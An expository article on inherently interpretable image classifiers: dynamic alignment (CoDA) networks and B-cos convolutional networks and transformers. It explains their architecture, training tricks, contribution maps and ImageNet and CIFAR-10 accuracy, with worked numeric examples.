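The researchers played the grid pointing game on 3 by 3 grids, with 500 grids from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImageNet. They compared the contribution maps with post-hoc methods, including input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM, applied to the same CoDA networks. They also tested occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in the output. On TinyImageNet they added LIME and RISE, which averages the network's outputs over thousands of randomly masked copies of an image. The contribution maps had the highest localisation scores on both datasets.

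These results could arise because post-hoc methods work poorly on this unusual architecture, so the researchers also applied the methods to a conventional ResNet-56 with 93.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. None localised classes in the ResNet as well as the contribution maps did in the CoDA network.

In the pixel removal test, the researchers deleted up to a quarter of each image, starting with the least important pixels. On CIFAR-10, the contribution maps ranked the pixels about as well as occlusion, which has an advantage here because it measures almost the same thing as the test. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, the network's confidence fell fastest when they used the contribution maps' ranking.

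The method used to delete pixels may have helped the maps. It set all six values of a pixel to zero, which corresponds to no colour, since r and 1 − r cannot both be zero. This removes exactly the amount that the map attributes to the pixel, although it can also change the weights of the remaining pixels.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations depend on what the network has learned. They reset the layers to random values one at a time, starting at the output, and the contribution maps changed considerably with each reset. Some post-hoc methods fail this test because their maps mostly reproduce the edges in the image.

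The maps are also detailed. For a photograph of a peacock, they highlighted the eyespots on the feathers, which GradCAM's coarse maps could not resolve.

### The cost of computing new weights for every patch

The third layer of the model for 100 ImageNet classes has 32 units, each with 288 weights. An ordinary convolutional layer of the same shape would store 9,216 weights and use them at every position. The CoDA layer computes a new set at each of 6,400 positions, or about 59 million weights per image. The networks with unit-norm scaling or squashing share one matrix B among all units in a layer to save memory and time.

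Weight bounding, which the extended paper added, avoids computing the weight vector at all. Let ‖A‖_F be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. Because ‖ABx‖ can never exceed ‖A‖_F ‖Bx‖, dividing by this product keeps the weight vector's length at or below 1. Without b, the output is then

(Bx)ᵀ(Aᵀx) / (‖A‖_F ‖Bx‖).

Both Bx and Aᵀx have only r entries, so the final dot product involves, for example, 32 numbers instead of 576. The weight vector's norm is usually less than 1, which lowers the maximum output, but better alignment with the input still increases the output.

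Training on ImageNet images for about 8,000 steps, with 16 images per step, took 14.1 minutes and 30.0 GB of memory with squashing, and 8.7 minutes and 9.7 GB with weight bounding. Weight bounding also allowed each unit to have its own matrix B, which the researchers believe is why the weight-bounded networks were slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10.

Even so, the 2021 work contains no result for a pure CoDA network on the full ImageNet dataset. The researchers said long training times had kept them from optimising the architecture, even for 100 classes. At the speed measured with squashing, one pass through the full dataset would take more than two hours.

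### Combining CoDA layers with a conventional network

The extended paper also tested hybrids, in which a trained ResNet processes the image first and CoDA layers classify it. Each contribution then comes from a position in the ResNet's output that summarises a region of the image.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers divided a ResNet-56 into five segments and replaced one to four of them with CoDA layers, starting at the output. Accuracy was 93.4% for the original network and between 93.4% and 93.8% for the hybrids. They computed contributions from various depths and scored them with the grid pointing game. The scores stayed high as long as only CoDA layers lay between the chosen depth and the output, but dropped once a ResNet segment was included. Apart from its biases, a ResNet is also linear for any given input, so the drop supports the view that linearity alone does not make an explanation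 useful.

On the full ImageNet dataset, the original ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy, while the hybrids fell from 74.7% to 71.4% as explainable CoDA layers replaced more of it. All the hybrids still began with ResNet layers, so their decisions could not be traced back to pixels through CoDA layers alone.

A simpler version of the unit was easier to scale. In the B-cos networks of 2022, each unit again has a single learned weight vector, of length 1, and reduces its output when this vector is poorly aligned with the input. Böhle and colleagues put such units into standard architectures and trained the resulting networks on all of ImageNet.

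## B-cos convolutional networks

The B-cos networks that Böhle and colleagues presented in 2022 are standard image networks in which the B-cos transform replaces every dot product.

### The B-cos transform

An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights and its input, wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w). The B-cos transform uses the unit-norm vector ŵ = w/‖w‖ instead of w and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

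B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

For an input x and unit-norm weights ŵ, the output of a B-cos unit has magnitude ‖x‖ |cos(x, ŵ)|^B and the same sign as the cosine. The designer chooses the exponent B before training. At B = 1, the output is ŵᵀx, the same as that of an ordinary linear unit with unit-norm weights.

For example, let ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The input has length 5 and cosine similarity 0.6 with the weights.

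| B | Extra factor | Dynamic weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.36 | (0.36, 0) | 1.08 |

The input (5, 0) also has length 5 but points in the same direction as the weights, so its output is 5 for every B. A larger B therefore lowers the output only for inputs that are not perfectly aligned with the weights. The output falls to half its maximum when the angle between weights and input reaches 60 degrees at B = 1, 45 degrees at B = 2, and about 37 degrees at B = 3.

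The transform is not linear when B is above 1. At B = 2, the unit in the example gives 3 for (3, 0) and 0 for (0, 4), but 1.8 for their sum, (3, 4). A stack of such layers can therefore represent non-linear functions without ReLUs.

A dynamic alignment unit computes a new weight direction for every input, whereas the weights of a B-cos unit have a fixed direction and only their length depends on the input.

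### Two layers

The following network has B = 2 and two layers. The first layer has two units, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has one unit, with weights (0.6, 0.8). The input is again (3, 4).

| Step | Dynamic weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.6 · (1, 0) and 0.8 · (0, 1) | (1.8, 3.2) |
| Second layer | 0.991 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.595, 0.793) | 3.609 |
| Both layers combined | (0.357, 0.635) | 1.071 + 2.538 = 3.609 |

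The factor 0.991 is the cosine similarity between (1.8, 3.2) and (0.6, 0.8). The first input value contributes about 1.071 and the second about 2.538.

For the input (5, 0), the same network has combined weights of (0.36, 0) and an output of 1.8. Each unit's weights have a fixed direction, but the combined weights can change direction because the scaling factors differ from unit to unit. In this small network, the combined weights roughly follow the input's direction.

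### Why a larger B favours typical patterns

Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect of B with a single unit that has to tell a red cluster of points from a second cluster. They compare two tasks that have the red cluster in the same place but the second cluster in different places. At B = 1, the best weights describe the boundary between the clusters, so they differ greatly between the tasks. As B increases, the two solutions converge until both point towards the red cluster.

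To see why, suppose a typical red input is (1, 0) and a typical input of the other class is (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. The table compares the boundary weights, (0.5, −0.87), which are perpendicular to the line halfway between the classes, with the prototype weights, (1, 0), which equal the typical red input.

| B | Boundary weights: red, other | Gap | Prototype weights: red, other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
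| 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | 1, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.03, −0.03 | 0.06 | 1, 0.03 | 0.97 |

The boundary weights separate the classes better at B = 1, but by B = 2 the prototype weights separate them better. If the other class moved to (0.5, −0.87), the boundary weights would have to change to (0.5, 0.87), but the prototype weights would work as well as before.

In their 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues call such weights "angular prototypes", because the unit responds to inputs that look like its weight vector. This makes the weights easier to read, but they show what a class looks like, whereas boundary weights show what distinguishes it from a rival class.

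To compare two likely classes for an ambiguous image, the researchers subtract one class's contribution map from the other's. Because both maps are complete, the difference sums exactly to the gap between the two logits. The images in their examples contained evidence for both classes.

### Loss function and scaling

Like CoDA networks, B-cos networks are trained with binary cross-entropy. This loss rewards a large logit for the correct class, whereas the more common softmax loss depends only on the differences between logits. Both kinds of network can produce a large logit only by aligning their weights with the input, so the loss encourages alignment. A larger B strengthens this effect by lowering the output of every poorly aligned unit.

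Because this loss treats each class separately, the probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. For one photograph of a bird, a B-cos network gave "goldfinch" a probability of 97.6% and "bunting" 94.08%.

A fixed constant added to the logits encourages the network to find evidence for the correct class instead of evidence against the others. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the constant is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so an output of zero corresponds to a probability of 10%. That output gives a loss of 2.3 for the correct class but only 0.11 for a wrong class, so pushing a wrong class's output further down reduces the loss very little.

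Suppressing poorly aligned units makes the network harder to train. Two random vectors with 576 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so at B = 2 an untrained unit of that size produces roughly 0.2% of its maximum output. Böhle and colleagues observed that the signal faded from layer to layer until the outputs were zero. They therefore multiplied every layer's output by a constant, which on CIFAR-10 was about 18 at B = 2 and 100 at B = 2.5, and divided the final output by another constant. These constants rescale all contributions equally, so the decomposition remains exact, but the researchers had to find suitable values by experiment for each architecture.

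### MaxOut units

In most of the 2022 networks, each neuron computes two B-cos transforms with separate weights and outputs the larger result. This is a MaxOut unit, a type of activation function from *Maxout Networks* (2013). The original version takes the maximum of several linear functions, so it can approximate any convex function and includes the ReLU as a special case.

For example, let a neuron with B = 2 have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

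| Input | Output with (1, 0) | Output with (0.6, 0.8) | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | 1.8 | 5 | 5 |

The neuron can respond fully to either of two patterns, which a single B-cos transform cannot do. It remains dynamic linear because it uses only one of its two weight vectors for any given input. The alignment pressure also remains, since the neuron can produce a large output only if at least one vector aligns with the input.

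A ReLU would preserve both properties too. Böhle and colleagues chose MaxOut because it made the networks much easier to train, possibly because neurons with a ReLU can get stuck at zero. In early experiments, using more than two transforms per neuron did not help further.

To turn a standard architecture into a B-cos network, the researchers replaced every convolutional and fully connected layer with B-cos transforms and MaxOut. They removed the ReLUs, biases, batch normalisation and max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region. They kept other features, such as connections that skip layers.

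### Turning W(x) into a colour picture

The six-channel encoding gives each colour its own direction, so the direction of a pixel's weights can be translated back into a colour. Böhle and colleagues draw the weights for a class in three steps:

1. At each pixel, add up the contributions of the six channels, and keep the pixel only if the total is positive.
2. For each primary colour, divide the weight of the colour channel by the sum of that weight and the weight of its inverted channel. The red value, for example, is w_r / (w_r + w_{1−r}).
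3. Make the pixel more opaque the longer its weight vector is. Pixels at or above the 99.5th percentile of length are fully opaque.

Suppose a pixel has the weights (0.08, 0.02, 0.01) for red, green and blue, and (0.02, 0.03, 0.09) for the inverted channels. Its red value is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. Its green and blue values, calculated the same way, are 0.4 and 0.1, and the three together make orange. The weight vector has a length of about 0.13. If the 99.5th percentile of the lengths is 0.2, the pixel is 64% opaque.

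The colours in the picture come from the weights alone, not from a masked copy of the photograph, so if the picture shows an owl, the weights contain an owl-like pattern. The picture leaves out all pixels that counted against the class, so only the contribution map accounts for the whole logit.

For classes such as "great grey owl", "centipede" and "school bus", the pictures often show specific parts of the image. For "gondola" and "golfcart", the weights in some images also match the background. The researchers consider this unsurprising, because the training doesn't require the network to use only the object.

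### The effect of B on CIFAR-10

To study B, Böhle and colleagues trained a simple network with nine convolutional layers and MaxOut units on CIFAR-10.

| B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.7% |
| 1.75 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 93.2% |
| 2.25 | 92.6% |
| 2.5 | 92.4% |

Accuracy peaked at B = 1.25 and then declined, but the localisation score rose significantly with B. Pictures of the weights for a horse or a car were hard to recognise at B = 1, where the network is an ordinary piecewise linear one, but resembled the object much more closely at B = 2.5.

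The sweep does not fully isolate the effect of B, because the researchers also used different scaling constants for each value of B, and in CoDA networks changing the temperature alone affected localisation.

A version with B = 2 and no MaxOut, in which the B-cos transform was the only non-linearity, reached 91.5%. Conventional ResNets with 20 and 56 layers reached 91.2% and 93.0%.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

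In 2022, Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos versions of four well-known architectures on the full ImageNet dataset and compared them with publicly available conventional models.

| Architecture | Conventional | B-cos | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% | +0.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% | −1.1 |
| Inception (v3) | 77.3% | 75.4% | −1.9 |

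The B-cos networks trained for 100 epochs, or full passes through the data. After 200 epochs with an improved schedule, the B-cos DenseNet-121 matched the conventional model's accuracy of 74.4%.

The B-cos networks have a size advantage in this comparison, because MaxOut nearly doubles the number of weights. The B-cos DenseNet-121 has 15.8 million parameters, while the conventional one has about 8 million. Böhle and colleagues also trained B-cos versions of about the conventional size. A narrower network with MaxOut reached 73.2% accuracy, and one of the original width without MaxOut reached 72.6%. At this size, the B-cos networks were 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the conventional one.

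Later work has improved on these 2022 figures. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues reported 72.1% for ResNet-34 and 73.6% for DenseNet-121 after 90 epochs, and 80.2% for the larger ResNet-152 after 600 epochs. In *B-cosification* (2024), Arya, Rao and colleagues reached 76.3% by converting a conventional DenseNet-121 that had already been trained.

### An earlier operator with a different purpose

An operator equivalent to the B-cos transform at B = 2, apart from a constant factor, already existed in *Decoupled Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). That paper split the dot product into a function of the vectors' lengths and a function of the angle between them, then tried alternatives for each. The equivalent combination multiplies the input's length by the squared cosine and keeps the cosine's sign.

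Liu and colleagues wanted higher accuracy, easier training and more robustness, not explanations. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a nine-layer network with this operator and no ReLUs had an error rate of 24.36%, compared with 26.01% for an ordinary network with ReLUs, so squaring the cosine need not reduce accuracy. But these networks used batch normalisation, whose constants leave a remainder in the decomposition. Without batch normalisation, the network with this operator did not converge.

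### Computing time

A B-cos layer first applies an ordinary convolution with unit-norm filters. It then computes the norm of each image patch, which is the same for all filters, and divides the convolution outputs by these norms to get cosines. Finally, it uses the cosines to rescale the outputs.

Computing scaling factors takes much less work than computing new weights for every patch. A B-cos layer without MaxOut needs only 204,800 scaling factors per image, while the CoDA layer of the same shape described earlier computes 59 million weights.

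Böhle and colleagues found that B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and to make predictions than conventional networks of the same size. They expected an optimised implementation to reduce this overhead significantly.

An explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas LIME ran the network on 500 altered copies of each image in these experiments.

### Localisation on ImageNet

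In the grid pointing game, tested on 500 three-by-three image grids, the contribution maps of all four B-cos architectures scored close to the maximum and higher than every post-hoc method tested on the same networks, including Integrated Gradients, GradCAM, LIME and RISE. The post-hoc methods also scored lower than the B-cos maps when applied to conventional versions of the networks.

GradCAM and LIME often scored well too, but their results varied more from grid to grid. Böhle and colleagues add that GradCAM covers only a small part of the computation. In DenseNet-121, it explains one layer out of 121, while W(x) covers the whole network.

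### Explaining single neurons

The same decomposition applies to any neuron, not only to class logits. The output of a neuron in layer l is one row of a matrix W(x) times the input, where W(x) combines only the layers up to l. The output can therefore also be split into pixel contributions and drawn in colour.

Böhle and colleagues used this to examine the DenseNet-121 that had been trained longer. They found the validation images that most strongly activated a neuron and visualized its weights for those images. Neurons in early layers tended to respond to simple shapes. For example, one neuron in layer 38 responded to curves. In layer 87 they found neurons for hands, wheels, faces and eyes, and in layer 120 one for streetcars.

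The weights of a wheel neuron showed wheels of different colours and sizes and from different angles, rather than one fixed template, because the layers below it rescale their own weights for each image. To check the labels, the researchers inspected the first 100 images for each of the neurons they presented from layer 87, and found that the explanations reliably highlighted the same concept. However, a neuron can activate strongly without being important for the decision. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues instead selected combinations of neurons that contributed strongly to the output, and found similarly specific features, including red bird beaks and faces with headgear.

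Several neurons responded mainly to watermarks. The researchers inspected the 500 strongest activations of one of them, neuron 341, and found that it consistently responded to text in the image or printed over it. These images came from only a fraction of the 1,000 classes, and some classes appeared far more often than others. A watermark is therefore a useful clue to the class in this dataset, even though it has nothing to do with the object. Developers could look for this shortcut when debugging the network, although the skewed distribution does not show how much neuron 341 adds to any class's logit.

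## Normalisation, bias terms and attention in B-cos image models

The B-cos networks of 2022 had no biases or normalisation layers. Their decomposition was exact, but the researchers had to find scaling constants by experiment to keep the signal from fading. Böhle and colleagues extended the design in a 2023 preprint, which was published in a journal in June 2024. They added normalisation layers to keep activations at a workable size and applied the design to vision transformers, which use attention and positional embeddings. Each of these components preserves the exact decomposition only if it multiplies its input by a matrix and adds nothing.

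### Normalisation as a dynamic linear step

A normalisation layer shifts and rescales an activation x:

n(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a group of activations, and training adjusts γ and β. Dividing by σ doesn't prevent an exact linear explanation, because even if σ depends on the input, it is a single number for any one input, so γ/σ can serve as a dynamic weight. β is an ordinary bias. Whether subtracting μ adds a second, less obvious bias depends on where μ comes from.

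Layer normalisation, the usual type in transformers, computes the mean from the current input. That mean is a weighted sum of the activations, so subtracting it is a linear step. For the activations (1, 3, 5), the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.633. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the third output is 1.225, which splits exactly into contributions of −0.204, −0.612 and 2.041 from the three activations, in order.

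Batch normalisation uses averages stored during training when it makes predictions. The stored mean μ is the same for every image, so subtracting it adds the constant −γμ/σ to the output, where σ is the stored standard deviation and γ is the learned scale. The learned shift β adds another constant. If μ = 3, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, an input of 5 gives 2.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and only the 2.5 depends on the input.

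| Version | Output | Contribution of the input | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch normalisation | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Without β | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Without β and μ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Removing only β makes the remainder larger in this case. B-cos networks therefore drop β from their normalisation layers and use uncentred batch normalisation, which rescales the activations without subtracting the stored mean.

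In layer normalisation, the gradient gives the wrong contributions. Doubling all the activations doubles both x − μ and σ, so without β the output stays the same. Input times gradient therefore sums to zero for every output, whatever its value. To get the right contributions, the software has to treat σ as a constant during the backward pass.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) point out in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, a forerunner of the extended paper, that normalisation can also weaken alignment pressure. In a B-cos network without normalisation, a unit that aligns better with its input produces a larger output, which increases the final logit. A layer that resets its input to a standard size breaks that link. Some pressure should survive batch normalisation, because it divides a channel's activations by the same stored number for every image, so a well-aligned patch still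 produces a larger value than a poorly aligned one. Experiments are needed to determine how readable the weights remain.

### Removing every additive constant

Bias-free normalisation comes from research on removing noise from photographs. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues wrote the output of a ReLU network as a matrix times the noisy image, plus a "net bias", and measured the size of this bias at different noise levels.

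The net bias was small when the noise was within the training range. In networks trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to 30 or 55, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the net bias grew very rapidly once the noise exceeded that range, and the quality of the denoised images fell sharply at the same point.

The researchers then removed the additive constants from every layer, including batch normalisation, in four kinds of architecture. All four could then handle noise levels that were not in their training data. One bias-free network, trained on noise levels of at most 10, still performed at state-of-the-art level at 90.

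Removing biases also helps denoising because it makes a ReLU network's output scale with its input, and an image with rescaled pixel values is still a plausible photograph. This property has no such obvious use in classification, and the accuracy figures below suggest that ordinary classifiers are less accurate without biases.

### How much of a decision the biases carry

A bias term can be large but unimportant if it raises the logits of all classes equally. Böhle and colleagues therefore examined how much the bias term contributed to the gap between the logits of the predicted class and the next-highest class, using CIFAR-10 networks that had a bias term. In some models, it accounted for most of the gap.

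Suppose a network gives "cat" a logit of 8 and "dog" a logit of 6.

| | Pixel contributions | Bias term | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Dog | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

The two contribution maps account for most of each class score (5 of the 8 points and 4.8 of the 6), but only a tenth of the 2-point gap that led the network to choose "cat". In such a model, subtracting one map from the other shows almost nothing about what separated the classes. This is a stronger argument for removing biases than the size of the remainder alone, because the part missing from the maps can decide the outcome.

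### Image edges in place of a bias

Removing the biases made the maps complete, but on CIFAR-10 it did not at first make them readable. Böhle and colleagues found that their bias-free models used image edges to raise the scores of all classes. The maps correctly showed these contributions to each logit, but the same strong edge pattern appeared in every class's map and obscured the evidence for that class.

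A network without bias parameters can still compute a constant offset from its input. The six-channel encoding makes this easy because the red value r and its inverse 1 − r add up to 1 for every pixel, so equal weights on those two channels contribute the same amount whatever the colour.

To make the maps readable, the researchers corrected them by the mean over all C classes:

corrected map for class j = s_j(x) − (1/C) Σₖ sₖ(x).

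Whatever contributes equally to every class cancels. In the following example with three classes, the image consists of edges and an object.

| | Edges | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Dog | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Ship | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Mean over classes | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Cat, corrected | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Two thirds of the original "cat" map lies on the edges, and none of the corrected map does. The corrected map is still exact, but it explains how far the "cat" logit is above the average logit, not the "cat" logit itself. The correction preserves differences between classes, so it doesn't affect the explanation of why the network scored "cat" above "dog". But it loses the absolute size of the logit, which matters because B-cos networks turn each logit into a probability separately.

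The lasting remedy was to change the training targets. Training with binary cross-entropy normally uses a target probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Böhle and colleagues replaced the 0 with 1/C, where C is the number of classes. This gives 0.1 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

The effect follows from the slope of the loss with respect to a logit, which equals the predicted probability minus the target. B-cos networks add a fixed constant to their logits, which gives a class with no evidence for or against it a probability of 1/C. Under the old target of 0, the slope for a wrong class is then 1/C, so training keeps pushing its score down indefinitely. Under the new target of 1/C, the slope is zero. The loss for a wrong class is therefore lowest when the input contributes exactly zero to its logit, and a pattern that shifts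 the logits of all classes together moves every wrong class away from this optimum.

### Accuracy of convolutional networks

In the extended paper, a B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.2 percentage points below the ordinary network and 2.4 points above an ordinary network without biases. Removing the biases alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, far more than the complete B-cos design did, so the B-cos transform seems to make up for most of what the network loses with its biases.

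Böhle, Singh and colleagues list the accuracy and size of each trained model in the code documentation for *B-cos Networks v2*. They also describe the new models there as more efficient and easier to train than those of 2022. The table compares some of these figures with those of the ordinary networks.

| Architecture | B-cos | Ordinary | Difference in points | Parameters of the B-cos model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
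| VGG-11 | 69.3% | 69.0% | +0.3 | 132.9 million |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 76.1% | −0.2 | 25.5 million |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | 74.4% | −0.8 | 8.0 million |

These comparisons are fairer than the 2022 comparisons because the B-cos models no longer have more parameters than the ordinary ones. The new DenseNet-121 is half the size of its predecessor and slightly more accurate after a similar number of training epochs.

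Greater depth did not help much under the standard schedule. The B-cos versions of ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 both reached 76.5%, although ResNet-152 has 60 million parameters to ResNet-101's 45 million. Longer training helped more, raising ResNet-50 from 75.9% to 79.5% and DenseNet-121 from 73.6% to 77.3%.

However, ordinary networks also improve with longer training and modern recipes, and B-cos models fell further behind these stronger baselines. The B-cos ResNet-152 reached just over 80%, 2.1 points below its ordinary counterpart. The B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design that borrows features from transformers, reached 77.5%, 5.0 points below its counterpart. The near-parity of ResNet-50 therefore applies to a short training schedule and an older architecture, not to the best ordinary networks.

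The choice of normalisation had a small effect that depended on model size. With uncentred batch normalisation, ConvNeXt-Tiny dropped from 77.5% to 76.8%, while the larger ConvNeXt-Base rose from 79.7% to 80.1%.

Böhle and colleagues report that their new models' explanations have high visual quality and score well on the grid pointing game, a quantitative test. So despite the worry about alignment pressure, normalisation did not make the weights as speckled as those of an ordinary network.

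### Why attention is already dynamic linear

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 tokens. Attention layers then combine information across tokens. For every pair of tokens, a layer computes a score using two learned matrices, Q (query) and K (key). The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each receiving token. A third matrix, V (value), transforms the tokens, and each token receives a weighted sum of the results.

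With all tokens collected in X, the layer computes

attention(X) = A(X)V · X,

where A(X) mixes information between tokens and V transforms the values within each one. The softmax makes A(X) a complicated function of the image, but for any one image it is just a table of numbers. The product A(X)V is therefore a matrix of dynamic weights, and attention needs no change to fit into the decomposition.

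For example, suppose two tokens have one value each, 2 and 4. In computing the first token's output, the attention weights are 0.25 for the first token and 0.75 for the second, and V multiplies each value by 0.5. The dynamic weights are therefore 0.125 and 0.375, and the output is 0.125 × 2 + 0.375 × 4 = 1.75. As with layer normalisation, a backward pass gives these weights only if the software treats the attention matrix A(X) as a constant.

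Attention rollout, a post-hoc method, uses only the A(X) part of this calculation. Böhle and colleagues show that this amounts to replacing every other component of the transformer with an identity matrix. Rollout also cannot show evidence against a class, because attention weights are never negative, but the full matrix W(x), which includes the remaining layers, can show such evidence.

### Which parts of a transformer become B-cos layers

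An attention layer can be dynamic linear without having readable weights. Its attention weights are bounded because they add up to 1, but an ordinary value matrix V can grow without limit. So can the output projection U, the matrix that combines the results of several attention calculations run in parallel. Training could then increase the layer's outputs by enlarging U or V instead of aligning them with the input.

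The January 2023 design turned both V and U into B-cos layers. In an ablation, Böhle and colleagues found similar accuracy with B = 2 and B = 1 for these two projections. The explanations remained well structured even at B = 1, presumably because the rest of the network still used B = 2. The simpler design in the extended paper converts only U and leaves V linear.

Q and K remain ordinary layers in both designs. They affect the output only through A(X), which determines how strongly one token contributes to another. Even with a bias in this calculation, the linear explanation would still be exact, because the bias would change the dynamic weights without adding a separate term to the output.

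As in the convolutional networks, B-cos layers replace the linear layers in the rest of the transformer, both in the blocks between attention layers and in the classifier.

The earlier work also moved layer normalisation inside the calculation of A(X), so that the tokens kept their length. With layer normalisation in its usual place, and with its bias, models trained on top of a shallow convolutional network barely used attention. The vectors that bypassed the attention layer were about 100,000 times as long as those coming out of it, and the attention maps had little structure. After the move, the two had similar lengths and accuracy rose significantly.

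### The remainder left by positional embeddings

Attention does not depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffling the patches of a photograph would not change the information each patch receives, or the output of a classifier that averages over all tokens. Most vision transformers therefore add a vector, called a positional embedding, to each token to encode its position in the image.

Let T(x)x be the tokens computed from the image, E the positional embeddings and M(x) the combined matrix of all later layers. The output is

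f(x) = M(x)[T(x)x + E] = M(x)T(x)x + M(x)E.

The first term is W(x)x, the sum of the pixel contributions. The second term does not come from any pixel, and it changes from image to image even though E is fixed, because M(x) depends on the image. Completeness therefore holds only if the positional embeddings are counted along with the image.

In the example above, suppose the token values 2 and 4 came from adding positional values of 1 and −1 to image values of 1 and 5.

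| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weight | 0.125 | 0.375 | |
| Contribution of the image | 0.125 | 1.875 | 2 |
| Contribution of the position | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| Output | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The remainder has the same form as the bias term in an ordinary network, and the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that such a term can determine which of two classes the network predicts. Users of a B-cos vision transformer can compute the remainder exactly and report it next to the map, but they cannot assign it to pixels.

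A transformer can learn about positions without this side effect. In the January 2023 design, Böhle and colleagues gave each attention calculation a learned table with one entry for every pair of positions, which they call an attention prior. In one version the model adds the table to the scores before the softmax. In the other, it applies a softmax to the table and multiplies the ordinary attention weights by the result:

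A(X) = softmax(scores) × softmax(table).

Positions then influence only the dynamic weights, and nothing enters the sum from outside the image.

B-cos transformers of three sizes were also consistently more accurate with the multiplicative prior than with positional embeddings. The researchers suspect that embeddings work poorly with B-cos units because a unit has to align with the sum of content and position, and may learn to respond to an object in one particular place. The prior did not significantly improve ordinary transformers in preliminary trials.

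The extended paper nevertheless uses positional embeddings, which keeps the models closer to standard transformers but loses exact completeness for the image. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) also leaves positional embeddings unchanged when converting trained transformers into B-cos models. Where these embeddings are vectors added to the tokens, part of the output still cannot be attributed to the image.

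### Accuracy of vision transformers

For transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, the performance lost by using the B-cos design depends strongly on model size. Böhle and colleagues list B-cos and ordinary models in four sizes, from Tiny (about 6 million parameters) to Large (about 179 million), with nearly the same number of parameters in each pair.

| Size | B-cos | Ordinary | Difference in points |
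|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 59.96% | 70.23% | −10.27 |
| Small | 69.25% | 74.47% | −5.22 |
| Base | 74.41% | 75.30% | −0.89 |
| Large | 75.06% | 75.71% | −0.65 |

A second series starts with a convolutional stem. This short stack of convolutional layers computes the tokens, replacing the single step that cuts the image into patches.

| Size, with convolutional stem | B-cos | Ordinary | Difference in points |
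|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 67.26% | 72.59% | −5.33 |
| Small | 74.50% | 75.76% | −1.25 |
| Base | 77.15% | 76.79% | +0.36 |
| Large | 77.78% | 77.87% | −0.08 |

The stem helps the B-cos models more than the ordinary ones at every size, and most of all at the smallest, where it adds 7.3 points. The Small B-cos model with a stem (21 million parameters) roughly matches the Base model without one (87 million).

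The gap narrows partly because the ordinary transformers hardly improve beyond a certain size. Without a stem, their accuracy rises by only 1.2 points from Small to Large, compared with 5.8 for the B-cos models. Large transformers usually need more data or stronger augmentation than this training provides, so parity at the Large size may be due as much to a weak baseline as to the strength of the B-cos models.

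Böhle and colleagues urged similar caution about their January 2023 results, because transformers are highly sensitive to augmentation, training length and regularisation, and they had used one simple training recipe for all models. They trained the transformers on features from the 13th, 38th or 87th layer of a fixed DenseNet-121. With the multiplicative prior, the B-cos transformers were at least as accurate as the ordinary ones in almost all combinations of size and depth. MaxOut doubled the parameters of their transformer layers, but the Small and Base models did just as well without it.

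Maser and colleagues now get more accurate B-cos transformers by starting from pretrained models than by training from scratch.

### Testing transformers on smaller grids

A convolutional network can process an image of any size, so it can take a 3 by 3 grid of full-size photographs as a single input. A transformer with positional embeddings is built for a fixed number of tokens. The grid would have 1,764 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but the model has learned embeddings for only 196 positions.

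In January 2023, Böhle and colleagues tiled four photographs into a grid of 448 by 448 pixels and shrank it to 224 by 224 so that the transformer could process it in one pass. This made each object appear at half the width it had in training.

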